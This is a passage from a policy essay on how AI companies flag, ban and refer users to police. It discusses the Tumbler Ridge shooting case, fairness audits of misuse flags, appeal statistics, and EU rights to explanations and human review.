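The rule gives strange results when B is very large. If B is a million times C, the threshold is one in a million, which is lower than the base rate of one in 100,000 in the ten-million-account example, so under the rule the company should act against everyone, flagged or not. That is tolerable for a mild response, and Anthropic came close to it when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It would be absurd for police referrals, because police could not properly investigate any of ten million reports. Each extra referral makes the others less useful, so a company can't treat B as fixed.

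### Tumbler Ridge

Police referrals are the hardest of these judgements, and the best-known case involves OpenAI. In June 2025, its software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers then considered both a ban and a referral, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from OpenAI's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it found no "credible and imminent planning".

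The Next Web (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen of the company's employees read the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some saw an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but company leaders decided against it.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed eight people and then herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account and gave it to the police.

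#### What failed

Eight months before the attack, OpenAI's software flagged the account for what its user had written, and the reviewers agreed that she had broken the rules. Information about who she was would not have improved the flag much.

The ban was a weak response to a possible killer. It took away one account, but it warned nobody who could have checked on her, and OpenAI could no longer see what she was writing there. A ban can work well against a spammer, who needs the service to do harm, but someone planning a shooting doesn't need a chatbot.

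OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return also failed, missing her second account. OpenAI's letter doesn't describe what she wrote there, so outsiders can't tell whether finding the account sooner would have changed anything.

The threshold for referral seems the most serious problem, mainly because it required imminence. That makes sense for deciding whether police should rush to a house. But if an attack is eight months away, a company that refers only imminent threats will do nothing except ban the person planning it. OpenAI had no step between a ban and a call to the police, such as asking outside specialists in threat assessment to review the case.

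OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today. She also wrote that work with outside experts on the criteria had begun "several months ago", before the killings. If the new criteria were in force by early February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had previously banned for violence, and might have referred this one in time. Any company that loosens its referral criteria should review its old cases under the new ones.

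#### The problem of hindsight

Unlike anyone reading about those conversations now, the reviewers in June 2025 didn't know what the user would do later. They may have seen many similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone. OpenAI has not published how many, and without that number nobody outside the company can say whether the decision was unreasonable at the time.

Under the decision rule, whether OpenAI should have referred Van Rootselaar's account to police depends heavily on how many other accounts looked like it. Suppose people would accept 200 mistaken police visits to stop one attack like this, and police could stop one in ten of the attackers they were warned about. The benefit of referring a real attacker (B) is then 20 times the harm of a mistaken visit (C), so the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If hers was one of 15 similar accounts and the only one belonging to a future killer,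 the chance that any given account was the killer's was about 7%, and OpenAI should have referred all 15. If there were 1,000, the chance was 0.1%, and referring them all would have meant 999 mistaken visits for a one-in-ten chance of stopping her.

The disagreement among staff is some evidence that her account stood out. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed how often reviewers recommended a referral, how often its leaders refused, and what happened in the other cases.

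#### Lawsuits and a bill in Canada

In early September 2026, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI. British Columbia's premier blamed the company for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued in California on 21 September, alleging that OpenAI had failed to tell police about threats made on ChatGPT. The attorney general, Niki Sharma, compared the case to the province's earlier ones against tobacco and opioid companies (Omid, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*, 2026).

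In June, the federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026). The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation at once if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. This response is mild enough to reasonably rest on fairly weak evidence, though it will also interrupt some novelists who are only writing fiction.

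The bill would require companies to tell a new regulator what criteria, "if any", they use for referrals to police, how many referrals they make and to which forces. The public version would omit the circumstances of each referral. The bill does not require companies to tell the police. Sharma had asked for such a duty, but The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls* (2026) reports that the federal minister told her the government preferred guidelines.

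These disclosures would help, but they would not solve the hindsight problem, because a company could comply without revealing how many flagged users it had decided not to refer or how many referrals turned out to be mistaken. There is still time to add a requirement to disclose these numbers. howardalaw (2026) wrote on 5 December in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* that the parliamentary committee had one day of testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

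### Police referrals in late 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or roughly one for every five million weekly ChatGPT users. Rijo points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter. It also did not name the countries involved or say how many referrals led to arrests.

If OpenAI now refers every account like Van Rootselaar's in the Tumbler Ridge case, as its letter implies, then judging by this number it probably detects hundreds of them a year rather than tens of thousands. Very few of those users can be future mass killers, though some may be planning other serious violence that police could prevent.

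OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and cited two news reports. One concerned a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer. Over about two months, he had allegedly written to ChatGPT about killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Police must therefore have detained him around 20 June, so OpenAI's warning came before the quarter its figure covers.

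The referral may well have saved a child's life. But the man denies guilt through his lawyer, who argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed and left out ChatGPT's replies. If so, the evidence has a real flaw, because a violent sentence can look quite different if the chatbot had just proposed a crime story. A company that refers a user should send the whole exchange.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. It already publishes similar counts. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests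 from governments for user data. Child abuse reports need less secrecy about method, since many rely on matches with known images, but publishing the number of violence referrals and their outcomes would not reveal any method either.

Anthropic has made at least two referrals of its own. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both from press reports. In one, a user told Claude on a Friday in August that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic banned him and called the San Francisco police the next Tuesday morning. He said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by 4 September.

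About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and wrote the following night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a review team read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her on a felony charge. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

Both referrals look reasonable, since each user had named a target and claimed to have a weapon. Brinsa doesn't object to them, but he criticises Anthropic's policies for describing what the company may do without specifying who decides, how quickly or by what threshold. Those omissions matter in the San Francisco case, where a delay from Friday to Tuesday was long if the threat was urgent, unless nobody had read the message until then. Anthropic was also judging a threat to its own staff, and a company may set a lower threshold for threats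 against itself than for threats against a school in another country.

### Whether companies should refer more cases

Giansante argues in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that AI companies should not choose their own threshold for reporting. Banks must report suspected money laundering, and health professionals must report patients who pose a serious threat. An AI company that does not report a threat faces no comparable penalty, so in her view its incentives favour doing nothing.

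There is also a practical argument for referring weaker cases. Police may know things that the company can't, such as whether neighbours have complained or whether there are guns in the house. The chance of violence might be 2% judging by the conversation alone, but 30% if there is also a recent report of threats at school, or almost zero if an officer learns that the user is writing a play. If police only check their records at first, this harms an innocent user much less than a visit would.

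Civil-liberties objections start with how the duty would affect everyone else. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes want Canada to regulate chatbots but warn against centring the law on police reports, which they think raises privacy and constitutional concerns and distracts from how companies design the products. An Epoch Times article on Bill C-34's AI provisions objects even to the current bill, because its duties are unclear and carry penalties of up to 3% of a company's global revenue.

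That worry is plausible, because banks dropped whole categories of customers after the HSBC settlement. An AI company that fears a fine for every missed threat could similarly refer anyone who mentions a gun in anger to the police. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge may already push companies in that direction, because OpenAI could lose a lot of money in them but loses almost nothing when police visit someone by mistake.

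People also tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. If users believe that an angry message can bring police to the door, some will stop writing such messages, including people who would never have hurt anyone and people who might have accepted help. That would be worse for both the users and detection. The harm from a mistake also depends on the police. An officer in one town may talk calmly to a frightened teenager, while a force elsewhere may beat him or use the report against his family.

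A narrow legal duty to refer could work, but who sets the threshold matters more than lowering it. A public body could set one standard for all companies and revise it as outcomes became known. It could also add the step that is now missing between banning a user and referring them to the police. Giansante mentions talks between the Canadian government and OpenAI about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations first. These experts could review several times as many cases as the police should, and most of the users would never have to deal with the police.

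### When a trait may raise the response

In the responses compared so far, every flag has been based on the user's conduct. Once conduct has justified a flag, a fact about the user can still affect the decision by changing how likely harm is, how much harm a response would prevent, or how serious a mistake would be.

Access to a weapon can change the first two. Suppose 2% of the users who make a certain kind of threat intend to carry it out, and 60% of those users have a gun, compared with 20% of the others. Having a gun triples the odds of intent from 1:49 to 3:49, which raises the probability to 5.8%. With the 5% threshold from the Tumbler Ridge example, the company would refer the user with a gun and not the one without. An attack with a gun would also probably kill more people, so B is higher and the threshold should be lower.

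When someone has made a threat, it is fair to consider whether they have access to a gun, because a shooter needs one to carry out the threat. Using nationality or religion would be unfair even if it happened to correlate with violence, because neither is part of the means. But gun access should count only after a threat, since almost every gun owner is harmless. For someone who has threatened nobody, tripling the odds raises the chance from one in 100,000 to only three in 100,000.

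How the company learned about the gun matters too. "I bought a rifle today", written just after a threat, is evidence of conduct and may show that a plan is advancing. A question about cleaning a deer rifle, saved in the chatbot's memory last year, is closer to a profile signal. The user may have since sold the rifle, or may have been asking for her father. A reviewer could reasonably use the old question to decide which flagged threat to read first, but it is a poor reason to send police.

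Age works differently, because a fifteen-year-old might be more likely than an adult to make a threat as a bad joke, or more likely to act on impulse. A company would need outcome data to know which effect is larger. Van Rootselaar was 17 or 18 when OpenAI flagged her account, but her case isn't enough to answer the question. The planned limits on weapons information for predicted minors don't depend on the answer, because they apply to teenagers who haven't threatened anyone.

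A user's age affects which responses are available and how much harm they could do. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the company may be able to involve a parent before it considers contacting the police, provided the threat isn't urgent and the parent isn't the target. An arrest could also do more lasting damage to a fifteen-year-old than to an adult. Youth is therefore often a reason for a different response, and sometimes for a milder one. A company should be surer of a user's age when deciding how to respond to a threat than when turning on a content filter, because a guess based on late-night activity could lead it to treat a dangerous adult as a troubled child.

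## Measuring errors by group and letting users contest a flag

A company that matches its responses carefully to the evidence can still make most of its mistakes about one group of users. Reviewing cases one at a time won't reveal this, because each wrongful ban looks like an isolated mistake. The company has to compare error rates across groups, and it needs appeals to find the mistakes that its own reviewers keep repeating.

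### The hit-rate test

The simplest comparison is how often flags on each group turn out to be right. The economist Gary Becker proposed a similar test for bank lending. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally safe minority applicants. Researchers later applied the test to police searches. If searches of black drivers turn up drugs less often than searches of white drivers, officers may be searching black drivers on weaker evidence.

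For an AI company, the hit rate is the precision of its flags in each group. It is usually more informative than the number of flags, since one group may commit more misuse. Counts can also mislead when the people deciding whom to flag or stop respond to evidence that the auditor can't see. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) gives the example of evasive behaviour that an officer notices at the roadside but that isn't in the records.

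Hit rates can mislead too, as *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can tell the low-risk drivers from the high-risk ones. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance apply the same threshold to both races, yet they find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. This problem, which statisticians call infra-marginality, arises because the hit rate is an average over everyone searched, including people far above the threshold, so it is weak evidence of where the threshold is.

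The same problem can hide real discrimination. Suppose an AI company has these suspicious accounts in two countries:

| Chance of misuse | Accounts in country A | Accounts in country B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 20% | 0 | 500 |
| 12% | 500 | 500 |

If the company flags every account with at least a 15% chance of misuse, its hit rate (the share of flags that are correct) is 60% in country A and 40% in country B, although the threshold is the same. If it then lowers the threshold to 10% for country A alone, it flags 500 more accounts there on weak evidence, but the hit rate falls only to 44%. An auditor who compared hit rates would still think country B was being treated worse.

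### Estimating the bar itself

Simoiu and colleagues responded with a threshold test, designed to estimate the bar directly. Their statistical model assumes that an officer judges each driver's chance of carrying contraband and searches if it exceeds a bar, which may differ by race and police department. The records contain neither the officers' judgements nor the bars, so they estimate the spread of risk in each group and the bar that together best explain how often police searched and how often they found contraband.

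Different search thresholds can produce the same search and hit rates. In one hypothetical case, police search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. If the threshold for red drivers is 30%, a threshold of either 35% or 25% for blue drivers could produce these figures. The first would discriminate against red drivers and the second against blue drivers. The threshold test chooses between such explanations by using data from many departments and assuming that race and department each shift the distribution of risk in a regular way. When Simoiu and colleagues applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that the hit-rate test could give misleading results in practice.

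*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) argues that few practitioners have the statistical knowledge to run a threshold test properly. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) offers an easier method, which compares both search rates and hit rates across groups. Under a common assumption about how risk is distributed, at least one of the two comparisons must point to the group that faces the lower bar, so an auditor can trust the result when they agree. The assumption does not always hold. In the second version of the red and blue example, both comparisons point to red drivers even though blue drivers face the lower bar.

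An AI company has an advantage over anyone studying the police. Its software gives each account a score and the company knows the threshold for a flag, so it can compare hit rates among only the accounts that barely crossed the threshold. In the two-country example, after the company lowers the threshold for country A, flags on these accounts are right 12% of the time in country A and 20% of the time in country B, which correctly shows that country A has the lower threshold. The comparison also works if the official threshold is the same for both groups but the software scores one group's accounts too high. Threshold tests are more useful for studying human reviewers, who may never have written down how sure they need to be before they ban someone.

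### The dispute over COMPAS

Even an auditor who knows every outcome has to choose which kind of error to compare. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants with high-risk scores reoffended at about the same rate.

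Both were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that the two kinds of fairness conflict whenever groups reoffend at different rates. The proof needs only the definitions of the error rates. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk, so the share of the whole group that it correctly rates high risk is the base rate times (1 − miss rate). For each correct high-risk rating there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong ratings by the share of people who don't reoffend, which is 1 − base rate, gives:

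false positive rate = [base rate/(1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − miss rate)

In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 35% for both races. The formula gives a false positive rate of (0.51/0.49) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.65, or 45%, for black defendants and (0.39/0.61) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.65, or 28%, for white defendants. The tool could equalize those rates only by becoming less precise for one race or missing more of that race's reoffenders. A tool that never wrongly rated anyone high risk would avoid this conflict, but no such tool exists.

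The proof doesn't clear COMPAS of bias. Records of reoffending depend partly on whom the police arrest, so the base rates may be distorted. Chouldechova also stresses that fairness is an ethical concept, not a statistical one. A court can use the formula to work out which combinations of errors are possible, but it has to choose among them on other grounds.

### Which error rate to compare for misuse flags

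The conflict is larger in misuse detection, where one group's base rate can be several times another's. In the ten-million-account example, a tenth of the accounts belong to a group whose misuse rate is five times everyone else's. Suppose the company's flags catch 80% of misusers and have a precision of 7.4% both inside and outside the group. The formula then implies that the company flags one in 2,800 innocent members of the group and one in 14,000 other innocent users. In the earlier table, where the false positive rates were equal, precision was 22% inside the group and 5.4% outside.

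The false positive rate, the share of innocent users who are flagged, matters most when comparing groups because nearly all users are innocent. If an innocent programmer is five times as likely to be flagged as an innocent user from another country, it helps her little that flags on her compatriots are right as often as flags on anyone else. A company can also estimate this rate fairly easily when misuse is rare, because almost every account in a group is then innocent. The rate is close to the number of flags in the group that reviewers reject, divided by the number of accounts in the group. The company doesn't need to know the group's base rate of misuse, which earlier scrutiny may have inflated.

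Precision still determines which response a flag can justify in each group. Neither 22% nor 5.4% would meet the 80% threshold for the ban discussed earlier. The miss rate matters to the victims of misuse, but a company seldom knows it well enough to compare it across groups.

When false positive rates differ between groups, it makes more sense for a company to look for the cause than to force the rates to match by demanding stronger evidence against members of the group wrongly flagged more often. Demanding stronger evidence would make the trait an input again and let more of the group's misusers through. If innocent members set off the detector because they run automated scripts, the company can train it to recognise harmless scripts and apply the same threshold to everyone. Some difference may remain, since false positive rates also depend on how risk is spread within each group.

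### Auditing with missing data

Most AI companies don't know their users' race or religion, and asking would create a sensitive record that many users would not want. They do know which languages people write in and which country they pay from. A company can calculate flags per 100,000 active accounts for each language and country, comparing accounts that use the service in similar ways. Otherwise, a cybersecurity classifier would seem biased against a country where many users are programmers. Both audits are useful because an audit by country might miss a fraud classifier that wrongly flags Turkish speakers in Berlin.

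OpenAI has done some of this work. Its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 says that human raters periodically check the output of its moderation systems, and that a new version of its moderation model improved in 98% of the languages tested. But OpenAI measured this on an internal test, which doesn't show how often the model wrongly flags real users in each language. An audit comparing flags on real accounts would complement the matched-prompt tests described earlier.

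#### Checking the reviewers

A company usually has only a reviewer's opinion that a flag was right, but it can test that opinion with a blind second review. Another reviewer reads the same conversation without seeing the first decision, the score, or the user's name or country. Suppose second reviewers reverse 16 of 400 bans for English conversations and 48 of 400 for Turkish ones. That gap is too large to be chance, and it suggests that the first reviewers judged the Turkish conversations less accurately.

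Two reviewers can still agree on a wrong answer, for instance if both misunderstand the same slang. To detect such errors, the company can mix in cases whose correct answer it knows, such as staged attacks and harmless conversations written by its own testers. Reviewers also can't be fully blind to the language of a conversation, and translation may lose the detail that would clear someone, so at least one reviewer should read that language well.

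#### Looking at accounts that nobody flagged

A company that examines only flagged accounts learns nothing about misuse that its detector misses. A random sample of unflagged accounts would contain almost no misusers, but reviewers can find more by sampling accounts that scored just below the threshold. If 20,000 accounts fall in that band and reviewers find three misusers among 2,000 chosen at random, the band probably contains about 30. Doing this separately for each group would help show whether the detector misses more misuse in one of them, though counts this small can't reliably show small differences between groups.

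A smaller sample from all the remaining accounts can help catch misuse that gets very low scores. Either way, strangers will read the conversations of people nobody suspects. The company should remove names first, read no more than it needs, and avoid penalizing users for minor rule violations it finds this way.

#### Why appeals are a biased sample

Appeals give reviewers information they lack, such as the contract that allowed a penetration tester to attack a server. But they come only from people who know how to appeal and think it worth the effort. Suppose a company wrongly bans 100 English speakers and 100 Vietnamese speakers, and 40 of the English speakers appeal but only 10 of the Vietnamese speakers do. If every appeal succeeds, the company's records will show four times as many wrongful bans of English speakers, even though it wrongly banned the same number from each group.

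Language barriers make such a difference likely. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a help page for users in Europe, asks people to write in English. OpenAI translates messages in other languages with its own tools and replies in English. A company can correct for missing appeals by reviewing a random sample of uncontested bans.

### What companies publish about bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes fuller figures than the other main company. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), last updated in July, reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned on appeal. The earlier figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*. The appeals figure for late 2025 comes from No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page that repeats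 the company's numbers.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5% |

Appeals succeeded 4.2% of the time in late 2024, 3.3% in late 2025 and 10.6% in the first half of 2026. Between the last two periods, bans grew almost eightfold and successful appeals grew about 25-fold. A larger share of Anthropic's bans may have been mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its staff may have become more willing to reverse a ban.

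These numbers leave the true error rate very uncertain. The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.37% of the total, which would be the error rate if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won. If the appealed bans were typical of all bans, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. The real figure is probably much lower, because someone who loses one of a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal.

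The totals also combine misuse cases with eligibility cases. Since late 2025, the reports have listed violations of Anthropic's regional rules, usage policy and terms of service as grounds for enforcement. A ban on an honest student in Shanghai may therefore count the same as a ban on someone running a ransomware gang. Anthropic could make the figures far more useful by breaking down bans and reversals by reason and by country or language.

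OpenAI's main transparency page gives no worldwide totals for bans or appeals. Besides the child abuse reports and emergency requests mentioned earlier, OpenAI lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations and 620 for other data in the first half of 2026. It also publishes separate spreadsheets on content moderation in the EU.

Social networks reverse a far higher share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the Digital Services Act began to apply. Most of those decisions probably concern posts, and a mistake about a post is easier to recognise than a mistaken ban based on months of private conversations. The gap therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic rejects too many appeals.

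### Wrongful suspensions at OpenAI

OpenAI acknowledged that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended" on 5 June 2026, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status messages. OpenAI reported that its services had recovered less than three hours after it started investigating. It emailed the users whose access it had restored, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), another copy of the messages.

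*OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*, a local news article, attributes the suspensions to an internal bug and says OpenAI did not disclose how many users it had suspended. Some users reported that an automated reply rejected their appeals almost at once. If so, the appeals system upheld suspensions that OpenAI soon recognised as wrong. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user with years of work in his account described an automated rejection after a ban on the same day. Support staff told him to appeal again. He had no way to find out whether his ban was part of the same incident.

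A company that restores wrongly flagged accounts in bulk may not record the corrections as successful appeals. An audit should count these corrections separately, or the published error rate could leave out the largest mistakes.

The other errors of 2026 were errors of judgement. On 23 October, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" two days after he had described reverse-engineering the software of his own Samsung television. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reports that he also lost about $500 in credit. OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and apologised. One of its researchers had already said publicly that the boundary was hard to draw and that the company had never prohibited reverse engineering. By then the case had caused an outcry online, and an unknown student banned for the same work could not have counted on that attention.

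After the wave of bans in early November, OpenAI's support account said it could not handle individual cases in a public forum and directed users to the appeal form. It gave no reasons for the bans, according to 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026). Users who said they were banned only because their accounts were linked to someone else's therefore did not know what they had to disprove.

A long appeal does much more harm when users lose access to their stored work. Anthropic lets people with banned individual accounts log in to appeal, export their data or delete the account. Other companies could do the same at little risk, since someone who misused the service has already seen their own old conversations.

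### Rights to reasons and human review in Europe

In the European Union, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right doesn't apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. The regulation also entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic of the decision.

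The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 makes it harder for a company to avoid these duties by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

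By the same reasoning, a misuse score could count as the decision itself if reviewers nearly always follow it. The comparison isn't exact, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies. In a closer case, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber in April 2023 over drivers whose accounts the company had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. The court found that Uber's staff had played too small a part for the decisions to count as human ones.

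A company can check whether its reviewers are reviewing flags properly by measuring how often they reject a flag and how long they spend on each one. If only 7.4% of a detector's flags are correct, reviewers who confirm nearly all of them can't be reviewing them properly. It is not yet settled which of an AI company's responses are significant enough for Article 22 to apply. Closing an account that someone needs for work is much more likely to qualify than giving a single answer from a weaker model.

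#### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users more detailed rights, but it may cover only part of a chatbot. Services that host users' content must give reasons when they suspend an account, including the facts they relied on and whether they used automated means. Online platforms must also let users complain for free for at least six months, and may not use software alone to decide the complaints. If a complaint fails, the user can take it to an independent dispute body. Lawmakers designed these rules for services that store or publish what people post, so they don't fit a private conversation with a model well.

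On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing risks to fundamental rights (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that these duties cover ChatGPT's search function, but that it is still unsettled whether they cover the chat function. They think chat might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

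The designation lets approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study risks to society. They could use this access to audit bans from outside the company if they can show that wrongful bans are such a risk. The designation doesn't by itself give a banned user a new right to complain.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their duties under the EU Digital Services Act differently. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT and its search function among the services covered, and says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions". Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai are within the law's scope. Independent appeals are hard to obtain. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, reviews decisions from six services, all of them social platforms such as Facebook and TikTok, according to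 its *Transparency Report* (2026).

### The argument that explanations help abusers

The main objection to giving reasons is that misusers read them too. Someone with 5,000 accounts could change one habit in each batch, see which accounts stay open and use the explanations to learn faster what triggers a flag. OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users with details and reasons, so it can say nothing when an explanation would be dangerous.

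The objection is strongest for account linking. A fraud gang that learns which feature of its computers linked its accounts can change that feature the same day. The objection is weaker when the evidence is part of the misuse. A company copying Claude can't stop sending large numbers of prompts without giving up much of the copying.

Silence about a flag also protects less than it seems to, because a misuser can infer from the ban itself that something gave him away. He can then use spare accounts to find out what it was, which an honest user can't do. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic faced complaints about this kind of silence when it launched Fable 5, and that within days it agreed to tell users when it rejected a request or sent it to a weaker model.

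An explanation can be useful without revealing how the detector works. The television researcher needed to know which conversations had caused the ban and that proof of owning the device would help, but he didn't need to know the classifier's threshold. A family banned for sharing a computer with a reseller needs to know that the company linked them to the reseller, so they can explain the connection. They don't need to know which technical identifiers matched.

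When explaining a flag to the user would reveal too much, an independent reviewer can examine the evidence instead. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of how her data had led to the result. If a company claims that the explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An AI company could similarly submit evidence from its most sensitive detection methods to an outside reviewer who can reverse a ban.

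Some notices should wait, because telling a user that the company has referred him to the police could lead him to attack sooner or destroy evidence. That risk justifies a delay while the danger lasts, but it doesn't justify withholding the reasons from someone the police have already visited and cleared.
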